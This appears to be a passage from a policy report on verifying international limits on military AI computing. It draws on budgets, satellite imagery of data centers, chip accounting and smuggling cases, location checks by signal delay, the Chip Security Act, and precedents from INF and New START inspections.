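Mexico proposed that experts first work out how to measure and compare budgets. Their work produced the UN reporting form, which the General Assembly adopted in 1980. The Soviet Union saw the experts' studies as a distraction from actual cuts, and the Eastern bloc declined to use the form throughout the 1980s. About two dozen mostly Western countries did use it, so the UN had a common definition of military spending but no figures from the Eastern bloc.

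Prices caused more trouble. The experts rejected ordinary exchange rates, partly because some governments set them by decree. In 1985 they calculated special rates for a few countries, based on the military goods and services each currency could buy. The method worked and showed that military prices differed from civilian ones, but the UN never applied it regularly.

By 1986 negotiators had agreed on nearly all the principles for a treaty, but not on a paragraph about transparency, comparability and reliable data. They still had not settled it when the talks ended without agreement in 1989. An expert group had warned in 1982 that verifying cuts would require checks on physical things, such as soldiers and equipment, as well as on economic figures.

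The Soviet Union finally accepted the reporting form in 1989, in a resolution it wrote with Britain. By then the form's purpose had changed from verifying cuts in military spending to building confidence by having states publish what they spent.

### How the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet spending

The official Soviet defense budget was about 17 billion rubles a year in the mid-1970s. Western analysts considered this far too low, so the CIA made its own estimate without Soviet cooperation. Its analysts counted the troops, missiles, tanks and other items they could identify, multiplied each count by an estimated price, and added up the results. They called this the building-block method.

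In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defense spending in rubles, and raised its estimate of defense's share of the Soviet economy from 6–8% to 11–13%. Most of the increase came from new evidence that prices were higher than the agency had thought, because Soviet arms factories were less efficient than it had assumed. If analysts correctly count 1,000 tanks but price them at 200,000 rubles each when they cost 400,000, they will underestimate spending on those tanks by half.

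The revision also changed the agency's account of what the money bought. CIA director William Colby had told a congressional subcommittee that the share spent on weapons and construction fell from about 40% in 1960 to about 20% in 1972. The agency now put the share at about 40% for the years since 1970. Critics doubted that mistaken prices could explain so large a change.

Estimates still depended on how defense spending was defined. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects* put 1977 spending at 53 to 58 billion rubles by American budget categories, and 58 to 63 billion by a broader definition that Soviet officials might have used. Walsh points to the uncertain value of the ruble, Soviet secrecy, and a command economy that spread military work across many ministries. No foreign government had been able to force the Soviet Union to correct its published defense budget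 of 20.2 billion rubles before Mikhail Gorbachev announced a figure of 77.3 billion, almost four times as large, in 1989.

The CIA estimated the cost of the Soviet Union's weapons from their quantity, and it knew more about the quantity than about the prices. Estimating a rival's computing power from its budget requires the reverse calculation, from cost to quantity, and is subject to the same uncertainty about prices.

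### From dollars to chips

The standard run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 116,000 chips for 100 days. Suppose each costs $50,000 installed, including its share of the servers and network:

purchase cost = 116,000 chips × $50,000 = about $5.8 billion

The run uses the chips for only part of their working life. If they last five years, or 1,825 days, its share of the purchase cost is:

cost of the run = $5.8 billion × 100 ÷ 1,825 = about $0.3 billion

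That is 0.24% of the $131.9 billion requested for the two US intelligence programs for fiscal 2027. The run's 556 gigawatt-hours of electricity would add only about $44 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

The price of $50,000 per chip is probably low if it has to cover the building and power equipment too. Amazon's plan to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of government computing comes to about $77,000 per chip, if each chip accounts for 2 kilowatts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, or $100,000 to $120,000 per chip on the same assumption. As another check, renting chips for the run would cost about $0.83 billion, at an assumed $3 for each of the roughly 278 million chip-hours it needs (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour).

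| Assumption | Cost to buy the cluster | Cost of the 100-day run | Run as share of $131.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 per chip, five years of use | $5.8 billion | $0.32 billion | 0.24% |
| $30,000 per chip | $3.5 billion | $0.19 billion | 0.14% |
| $77,000 per chip | $8.9 billion | $0.49 billion | 0.37% |
| $110,000 per chip | $12.7 billion | $0.70 billion | 0.53% |
| $50,000 per chip, three years of use | $5.8 billion | $0.53 billion | 0.40% |
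| Rented at $3 per chip-hour | None | $0.83 billion | 0.63% |

The run costs less than 1% of the intelligence request in every case. But these percentages understate how visible the purchase of a new cluster might be, because US agencies generally need approval for the full price of equipment before they order it. A government-owned cluster bought in one year would cost $5.8 billion, or 4.4% of the two programs' total. The military intelligence request rose by $16.4 billion in a single year, about three times that price, so an analyst could tell that the increase was large enough to cover the purchase but not whether anyone had made it. If a contractor owned the chips, the budget would include only the contractor's fees. A government willing to wait 300 days for the run to finish could also buy just 39,000 chips, for $1.9 billion.

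China's budget is no more revealing. SIPRI estimates that Chinese military spending grew by 7.4% in 2025 to $336 billion, an increase of about $23 billion. A $5.8 billion cluster would account for about a quarter of that increase.

Estimating the number of chips from a known budget is also imprecise. At prices between $30,000 and $110,000 per chip, $5.8 billion would buy between 53,000 and 193,000 chips. If the analyst knows only that between a quarter and all of the money was spent on AI hardware, the low end falls to about 13,000. The highest estimate is then almost 15 times the lowest, and the analyst still does not know what the chips computed.

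If a state's military budget is very large, a foreign government can safely conclude that the state could afford a run on the standard cluster. If Congress funded the Pentagon's $29.5 billion request for the AI Arsenal, the money would buy about 268,000 chips even at $110,000 each, more than twice the number in that cluster. A small budget does not prove that a state couldn't afford the run, because the money may come from somewhere else. Iran, for example, also pays for its military with off-budget oil revenue, according to a SIPRI researcher quoted in Dawn.

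### Trends, buildings and questions

Published budgets are more useful for following one country over time. If a country leaves out the same items every year, its total will be wrong but the trend may still be right. SIPRI recommends its data for comparisons over time and warns that spending does not directly measure military capability. For example, the budget line containing the AI Arsenal would grow from $474 million to $30.7 billion, an increase an analyst can see without knowing chip prices.

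Construction budgets can also show where a facility will be. The US military lists most building projects by base, and from 2009 its public requests included a data center for the NSA at Camp Williams in Utah. Several years before it opened, foreign governments knew its location and roughly what the building would cost. They could use the location to monitor the site by satellite, but they did not learn how many machines it would hold.

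A published budget also lets a government question a rival without revealing any intelligence. If the budget shows that electricity spending at one base has tripled, a diplomat can ask why. The rival may answer falsely, but it then has to keep its later statements consistent with that answer.

### Legislators and auditors with clearances

Some people inside the state can see more than the published totals. Members of the US intelligence committees can ask how many chips an agency is buying, who will use them and for what. Congress can also forbid spending on a particular activity, so it could write a limit on training runs into law and make agencies report on their compliance.

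A foreign government that reads only the public budget law can wrongly conclude that a program has ended completely. In 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon program to search large databases for signs of terrorism. But a classified annex allowed some of its tools to continue for foreign intelligence, and journalists later traced parts of the work to an office based at the NSA.

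Auditors' access to secret spending varies by country. In Germany, a small confidential committee of the Bundestag approves the intelligence services' budgets, and the federal audit office examines their secret accounts. In the United States, a 2011 intelligence directive generally keeps information about intelligence funding from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. China has no comparable outside check. Its legislature approves a defense total, while military auditors answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

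A rival has little reason to accept a clean report from a domestic oversight body, since its members owe loyalty to the state they are checking. Domestic oversight still makes cheating harder, because more people have to know about a secret cluster or be deceived about it, and any of them might talk. Auditors can also require agencies to keep invoices and delivery records, which foreign inspectors could examine later if a treaty gave them the right.

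### A separate line for compute

Governments could make military computing easier to track by adding a line for it to the UN form or the OSCE exchange. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) supports voluntary transparency declarations for emerging technologies, including military AI. The board expects these to remain non-binding in the near term and warns that "transparency alone is no longer a sufficient mechanism of accountability".

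A compute line measured in dollars would have most of the same problems as the Cold War talks. Governments would have to agree on prices, on whether rented chips count, and on how to divide the cost of a data center that serves both an army and a university. Some would also have reasons to stretch the definition. Defense News (2026) reported that NATO members have agreed to spend 5% of GDP on defense by 2035, of which up to 1.5 points may go to loosely defined "defense- and security-related" items. A government short of that target could count a civilian data center as security spending, while one trying to stay below a limit on military computing could count a military data center as civilian.

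Chip-hours would work better. They need no exchange rate, they cover rented machines as well as owned ones, and they relate directly to a limit on training. On the standard assumptions, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs 278 million chip-hours at 40% utilization and 111 million at 100%, which is impossible in practice. A state that truthfully reported fewer than 111 million military chip-hours over a period could not have completed the run on those chips in that time. The state would have to specify the chip model, since a faster chip needs fewer hours.

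The form depends on governments reporting truthfully. A government could report 50 million chip-hours and use 300 million, and nothing on the form would expose it. The states that matter most may also refuse to report, given that the United States, China and Russia have stopped sending the UN even a total for their military spending. Two governments would find a private exchange easier to accept than a public one, but each would still be telling its main rival how much computing its military has.

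A budget line for computing would be most useful alongside other evidence. Suppose a state reports that its armed forces have 10,000 AI chips, which would draw about 20 megawatts, and satellites then find a military data center drawing 231 megawatts. The other side could challenge a specific figure, which it couldn't do if the defense budget had no entry for computing. The mismatch wouldn't prove that the state had carried out a forbidden run, because the site might hold other equipment.

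## Finding data centers and counting chips from outside

A military data center that draws 231 megawatts is hard to hide from satellites because it needs large outdoor machines to bring in power and carry away heat. A rival government can look for those machines without asking permission. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compiled an early catalogue of such methods, known as national technical means. They listed remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers, and described how a determined state might evade each one. Their precedents came from other fields, such as nuclear monitoring and financial crime. Researchers have since measured real AI data centers from public images, which provides better evidence of what satellites can reveal.

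### What satellites can see

Epoch AI, a research institute, runs a public database of AI data centers. Its analysts usually learn of a site from news reports or company announcements and then search satellite images of the area. Epoch AI's *Methodology* distinguishes an AI data center from a factory or warehouse by the combination of cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the building, rows of backup diesel generators, and a substation that connects the site to the power grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that a building of similar size surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse.

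Most of these features are visible in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, which anyone can buy for $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Free images are coarser, but they still show when builders clear land and put up roofs. The Federation used images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, to show that company announcements did not always match the activity there. A verifier could check a state's declared construction schedule the same way.

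Epoch AI's analysts also make rough estimates of a site's power from its cooling equipment. They count the cooling units, measure their fans, and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to calculate how much heat the equipment can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Where they had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, although they had partly tuned the model on the same data. They expect a typical power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

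The model can produce large errors when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Substations also vary, and in China and the UAE they are often inside buildings.

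Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. An intelligence agency's detection rate could be higher or lower. Epoch AI concentrates on American sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so some of the missing capacity is outside its search. But its analysts could also use company announcements and published local government permits for many of the sites, which they would not have for a secret base.

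Detection depends mostly on a site's size. Epoch AI warns that it may have missed a significant amount of computing spread across many sites below 100 megawatts. The Federation limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centers. Satellites should therefore find the standard 231-megawatt cluster if it is on one campus, but they could easily miss it if a state divides it among ten sites of 23 megawatts.

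### Heat and electricity

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging promising because that heat is hard to mask, even when the building is out of sight. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a data center is operating. Few armies would let a rival fly a drone over a base, so a verifier would usually have to rely on much more distant sensors.

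A state could put the data center underground and pump its heat into a large body of water. Removing 231 megawatts of heat would take about 11 cubic meters of water a second if the water warmed by 5°C. A large river or the sea could absorb that, but the pumps and pipes would themselves be substantial construction projects.

A verifier could also find the same site through its electricity use. They might obtain power grid records through espionage, or look for a substation and high-voltage lines that are too large for a base's declared purpose. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating the FLOP a site performed from its energy use, but they expect coarse measurements to detect only large violations. The estimate also assumes the electricity went to AI chips. A data center inside a power station can take its electricity before it reaches the public grid, and an analyst may mistake a data center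 for some other plant that uses a lot of power.

Small data centers are hard to detect from their power use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 5,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips need about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, enough to power such a cluster. Armed forces also have their own power sources. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors that can each produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Scher and Thiergart think a state could covertly assemble the power for a large run, though not easily.

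### Suppliers and insiders

Purchases can lead a verifier to a site before anyone builds it. Customs records may show a country importing far more AI chips than its declared data centers need, and banks can flag unusually large payments to chip suppliers. These signals are strongest for a single large foreign order, such as the $5.8 billion purchase of the standard cluster. They are weak if the buyer divides the order among shell companies, uses older chips, or buys from domestic factories. A military can also order through a cloud company that would import thousands of chips anyway, so the shipping records look normal.

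A person inside the program can reveal what the chips are computing, which no outside sensor can do. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. All three could begin without new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *p* of reporting it in a given year, then:

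chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If that chance is 0.1% per person, a secret known to 50 people has about a 5% chance of getting out within a year. With 500 people the chance is 39%, and with 2,000 it is 86%. Assuming independence makes leaks look more likely than they are, because a security service screens everyone in a secret program for loyalty and punishes leaks. A state can also keep the group small, or tell most of the staff that the computers are for something else.

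Governments can try to increase *p* with money and protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' funds. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). These programs reward people for helping their own government enforce its laws. An engineer at a secret military site would instead be reporting on the government to a foreign rival, and almost all states would see that as espionage. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews with staff, so that an employer cannot simply block them from contacting the verifier.

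An intelligence agency can recruit sources without the other state's agreement. Baker and colleagues point out that evidence from these sources is harder for third parties to verify. An agency that learns of a secret run from one engineer may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing that engineer.

### Why finding a classified site leaves most questions open

A rival government may locate a classified site, such as the NSA's data center in Utah, without learning how many chips it holds. To estimate the number of chips at a commercial site, Epoch AI estimates which chips the owner has bought, assumes that a new building contains the latest of them, and divides the site's power by the power each chip needs. For a classified site, there is usually no public record of purchases to start from.

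Suppose analysts estimate a military site's total power at 231 megawatts, with the error factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI considers typical. The true figure may be between 165 and 323 megawatts. At 1.5 to 2.5 kilowatts per chip, the site could hold between 66,000 and 216,000 chips, a wider range than the earlier 92,000 to 154,000.

Even an accurate power figure can be misleading, because some chips do much more work per watt than others. Epoch AI compares sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. The figures below are from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, about a site in Inner Mongolia, and *Google Omaha*. The power figures cover only computing equipment, and the last column assumes 40% utilization.

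| Site and date | Power | H100-equivalents | Power per H100-equivalent | Days for a run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 kW | 181 |
| Omaha, 2026 | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.2 kW | 73 |
| Horinger, projected for early 2028 | 351 MW | 141,000 | 2.5 kW | 104 |
| Omaha, projected for mid-2028 | 395 MW | 904,000 | 0.4 kW | 16 |

The two sites would use similar amounts of power in 2028, but Omaha would have more than six times the computing capacity. An analyst who assumed that a secret American site used chips like Huawei's would therefore greatly underestimate its capacity. Based on the 2026 figures, one visible Chinese site using chips designed in China could complete the standard run in about six months if it did nothing else.

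Cooling units also look the same whether the chips behind them are training a model or running one. Even for commercial sites, Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is renting the chips, and it marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as speculative. The Federation of American Scientists argues more narrowly that governments can use satellite imagery to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity.

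### Spreading a run over small sites

Engineers can train one model across several connected data centers, a method called distributed training. In one common arrangement, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data. The sites then exchange and combine their adjustments to the model, so every copy learns from all the data.

The connection between sites limits how often they can exchange adjustments. For a model with a trillion numbers of two bytes each, one full set of adjustments is 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the sites exchanged adjustments every few seconds, their chips would spend most of the time waiting. If they did so once an hour, the transfer would take about 4% of the time. The model may learn less efficiently when its copies drift apart for an hour, and researchers are working to reduce that loss.

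Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites with 5,000 each. They expect a state violating an agreement to accept a significant loss of efficiency, and say a run costing 30% more would be well within its budget. The standard cluster, divided the same way, would need about 23 sites of 10 megawatts each.

Google was already training across data centers before 2024. It trained its Gemini Ultra model on groups of 4,096 chips in several data centers, and the groups exchanged results over its own fast network. Outside estimates range from 12 to 19 groups, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips. Google did not say how many groups were in each building, so this example doesn't show that a training run works equally well when every group is in a different city.

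More recent evidence is thin. In December 2025, China opened a research network that connects computing centers in 40 cities. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports a claim that the network is 98% as efficient as a single data center. Introl is a vendor and published this on its company blog, and the figure doesn't show that anyone has completed a leading training run across all those cities. A cautious verifier should assume that a state can spread a large run over several substantial sites. It is less certain whether the state could use two dozen small ones at an acceptable cost.

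A state that uses more sites gives a verifier more chances to find one. If an intelligence agency has a 5% chance of discovering each of 23 sites, and the chances are independent, it has a 69% chance of discovering at least one. More sites also require more builders and operators who might talk. But a 10-megawatt building is not suspicious by itself, so the agency would still have to show that the building contained AI chips and was being used together with the other 22.

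### The case for tracking chips

Scher and Thiergart conclude that an international agreement should focus more on chips than on buildings, because a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. They also note that most data centers have little to do with AI, which accounted for less than 20% of data center power use in the estimate they cite. A government that had to declare every data center above 5 megawatts would reveal the location of sensitive classified networks, even those without AI chips. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant advanced chips, so inspectors could monitor production there.

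The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work recommends the same priority. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data centers, since finding a large undeclared building can show that the chip records are wrong. Tracking chips protects the secrecy of military sites without AI chips, but the armed forces would still have to account for the AI chips they have.

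### Balancing the chip accounts

Chip accounting works like stocktaking in a warehouse:

expected stock = opening stock + chips made or imported − chips exported − chips scrapped

The verifier compares the expected stock with the number of chips installed in declared data centers or held in storage. If chips are missing, either the records are wrong or someone has moved the chips to an undeclared site.

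The records depend on a chain of custody, meaning an unbroken account of who has held each chip. A factory could give every chip a serial number and record its sale to a server maker. The server maker would record the chip's arrival and later sale, and so on until a recycler destroys it. Both parties' records of each transfer should match.

A state could hide chips when they are made or when they are recycled. Chipmakers cut many chips from each silicon wafer and discard the faulty ones. If a factory gets 48 working chips per wafer but reports 45, it can hide about 100,000 chips from 33,000 wafers. If a stock of ten million chips has a working life of five years, about two million reach the end of it each year, and falsely reporting 5% of those as destroyed would also hide 100,000.

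Small percentage errors are enough to conceal a large cluster. In an illustrative stock of ten million chips, a 1% error is 100,000 chips, nearly the 116,000 in the standard example. The table shows how such an error might build up over a year, again with illustrative numbers:

| Entry | Chips | Error | Error in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 7.0 million | 2% | 140,000 |
| Made or imported | +4.5 million | 0.5% | 22,500 |
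| Scrapped | −1.5 million | 3% | 45,000 |
| Expected stock | 10.0 million | 1.5% | 149,000 |

The combined error is less than the sum of the three because independent errors partly cancel out. Most of it comes from the opening stock, which buyers acquired before anyone was tracking chips for a treaty. If governments could reduce that error from 2% to 1%, the combined error would fall to about 86,000 chips. It would also shrink as older chips wear out and tracked ones replace them. A country with a million chips would have smaller errors, since 1% of its stock is only 10,000.

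Today's real stock is uncertain by much more than 1%. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers between 30% and 79% of world capacity, so the total could vary by a factor of about 2.6 even if its figures for individual sites were exact. Those figures also have errors, and they measure computing capacity, so an inspector could not use them to check a list of serial numbers.

Governments would also have to agree on which chips to count. Scher and Thiergart use the definition of an advanced chip in US export controls, which officials have already had to revise. Scher and Thiergart worry that developers may one day be able to pool large numbers of gaming chips for a training run, though they expect insiders or intelligence agencies to notice an attempt to collect so many.

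As algorithms improve, chip counts must become more accurate. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, developers could match the result of the standard run with about 39,000 chips after one year and 13,000 after two. Accountants would then need to find a discrepancy of 0.13% in a stock of ten million chips.

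### Smuggling and China's own chips

Smuggled chips enter a country's stock without appearing in its import records. TechRound reported that US prosecutors have accused China-linked groups of trying to move more than $160 million of Nvidia chips into China. In a larger case that followed in March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips there, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. At $50,000 per installed chip, that sum would buy 50,000 chips, or 43% of the standard cluster. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

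Prosecutions reveal only the smuggling that investigators have discovered, and some of those shipments may never have arrived, so they can't provide a total for the chip accounts. But even one alleged scheme may be larger than the margin of error that accountants would need to stay within.

Chips made in China are also missing from import records. Huawei is the leading Chinese designer, but its output is still small, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each unit. Huawei's chips would then provide about 1% as much total computing power as Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, that share would rise to about 11%.

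The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping US export controls, calculates that even if Huawei's production grew a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. It estimates that three million H200 chips from the United States would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Imports would therefore make up most of China's stock if Washington allowed them on that scale. Nvidia has now stopped selling licensed H200s in China, according to Faisal.

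Treaty inspectors could not safely ignore Chinese factories just because they are far behind, since even a small share of a very large output can be enough for a secret military cluster. If Nvidia produced the equivalent of ten million standard chips in a year, 1% of that would be 100,000. Tracking memory could provide a second check on those factories. If each AI chip needs six memory stacks, 600,000 stacks missing from the records could supply 100,000 undeclared chips.

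### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Records say where a chip should be. A signal can test whether it is still in that part of the world. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the time for the round trip. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply puts an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

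The time a chip takes to reply to a server limits how far away it can be. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply after a round trip of 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 500 kilometers away by fiber, or 750 kilometers if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The nearest part of China is almost 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need about 20 milliseconds to reply over fiber. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location further.

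*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey 2026) reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. It is least reliable against a capable state. MIRI warns that current security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the secret digital key that identifies a chip. An ordinary computer in Singapore could then use the key to respond in place of a chip running in China.

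The method is also too imprecise to detect a transfer to a nearby military site. Moving chips from a company in Malaysia to China adds many milliseconds to the round trip, but moving them from a Chinese university to a military base 20 kilometers away changes it by only about 0.2 milliseconds, which ordinary variations in network traffic could hide.

Nvidia already offers software that estimates a chip's location from its response time to Nvidia's servers. Installation was optional, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described as a weakness, since smugglers have no reason to install it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for customers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips. Faisal reported that US officials could use the data for audits.

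### The Chip Security Act and military buyers

The US Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026), a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Semafor reported in August that the bill had opponents in the White House. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval supporters needed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress had not passed the defense bill as of December 4, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

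The chip industry has disagreed about whether the checks would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said staff from Nvidia, an association member, had told him privately the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) added that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

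The act would not necessarily require signal checks. The version Huizenga (2026) offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, also lets the Commerce Department accept periodic audits or a trusted company's statement that all the chips are accounted for. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be a surprise, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection follows from the amendment's wording.

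The US military's own chips would probably be exempt. Huizenga's text covers exported chips and excludes chips in the United States, where the Pentagon is likely to put much of its computing. It also allows the Commerce Department to set different requirements for different regions and buyers in light of national security interests, so officials could give an allied army lighter requirements. A practical obstacle is that armed forces keep many classified computers off the public internet, so a commercial server can't reach them, and few commanders would want those computers to report their location.

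The act might help American officials notice that an exported chip has gone missing, but they would not learn from it whether the chip is at a Chinese military base. It also would not cover chips that Huawei makes for the Chinese market. US officials could use the act to keep a record of chips abroad, but it would not help China find out how many chips the Pentagon has.

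## How arms control inspects secret sites

Satellites and customs records leave the number of chips in a military data center uncertain. Inspectors could count the chips on site, but only if the owner let them in. Armed forces have let rivals inspect missile plants, submarine bases and chemical weapons depots. They kept most of their secrets by agreeing in advance on what inspectors could look at and measure, and which tools they could bring.

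### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the INF Treaty to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union had assembled one of these, the SS-20, at a plant in Votkinsk, and wanted to go on assembling a permitted missile, the SS-25, there. The two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. A reliable difference was inside the canister, where the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07 meters.

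Negotiators found a way to check for that 20-centimeter difference without letting Americans into the plant. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. At Votkinsk the procedure had five steps:

1. Large shipments had to leave by a single gate next to the American compound. The plant could have at most two other exits, and sensors covered those.
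2. Soviet officials told the inspectors about any shipment big and heavy enough to be an SS-20, and whether it contained a missile.
3. The inspectors measured the vehicle and let it go if it was too small. The treaty also allowed them to weigh it, but the United States chose not to install scales.
4. If it contained a missile, they pulled the railcar through CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of the second stage.
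5. Eight times a year, they could choose a missile and have its canister opened.

The openings were more a deterrent than a reliable test. If the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and one was a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10% chance of finding it. If ten were disguised, the chance of finding at least one would be 67%.

Soviet inspectors had the same rights at a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. They walked a two-mile fence and watched 400 to 500 vehicles leave each week. They used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check any cargo that might be larger than 3.68 by 1.02 meters. Nearly all rights were reciprocal, so a decision about one plant affected the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* identifies this as a major complication for the planners.

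CargoScan caused the worst dispute. On March 1, 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant before Soviet officials had accepted the machine as ready for use. The Americans kept the car in their compound for eight days. Soviet officials then removed it and sent out two more, all without a scan. Secretary of State James Baker protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and scanning began by the end of the month, when the treaty had been in force for 21 months. According to The Moscow Times (2015), opponents such as Senator Jesse Helms had used the delay to argue that peace was not verifiable. A data center treaty that depended on new equipment could face similar trouble.

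The gate inspections ended on May 31, 2001, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA). The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the treaty lapsed in August 2019, after President Trump withdrew, citing Russian noncompliance. A different manufacturer made the missile in dispute, the 9M729, so inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would not have seen it even if they had stayed.

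### A number on every missile

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Unlike START, the 1991 treaty it replaced, it did not station permanent inspectors at factory gates. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* attributes the change partly to both governments' desire for a simpler and cheaper system.

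The new system worked like the chip accounts described earlier, but with far fewer items. Each country gave the other a list of its missiles and bombers twice a year and reported changes in between. Every missile and bomber had its own number. START had required these numbers for missiles on mobile launchers. Inspectors could read them from the launch canister under the US State Department's *Annex 6 to the Inspection Protocol*. New START extended the numbers to all long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner applied the number with its own technology, could never change it, and repeated it on the canister. Inspectors could therefore identify a missile without opening anything, and they read the number from a spot their escort chose.

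Surprise inspections discouraged false entries in the lists. A team announced its visit but named the site only after landing. Staff there then had to stop moving the items under inspection. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The crew covered its warheads before the inspectors came in, so the inspectors could count them without seeing the design. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that New START was the first treaty to check actual warhead numbers. Under START, inspectors had confirmed only that a missile carried no more than the maximum assigned to its type.

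The hosts also supplied scale drawings that showed the inspection boundary and every structure meant for the declared items. The drawings had to include the outlines and vehicle entrances of underground structures. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, inspectors made 18 visits a year before the pandemic, and negotiators had agreed on their tools down to flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape".

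### Arms control after February 2026

New START expired on February 5, 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and ended its data exchanges. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, American officials used satellites and other intelligence to conclude that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number. With inspections, they could have checked individual missiles.

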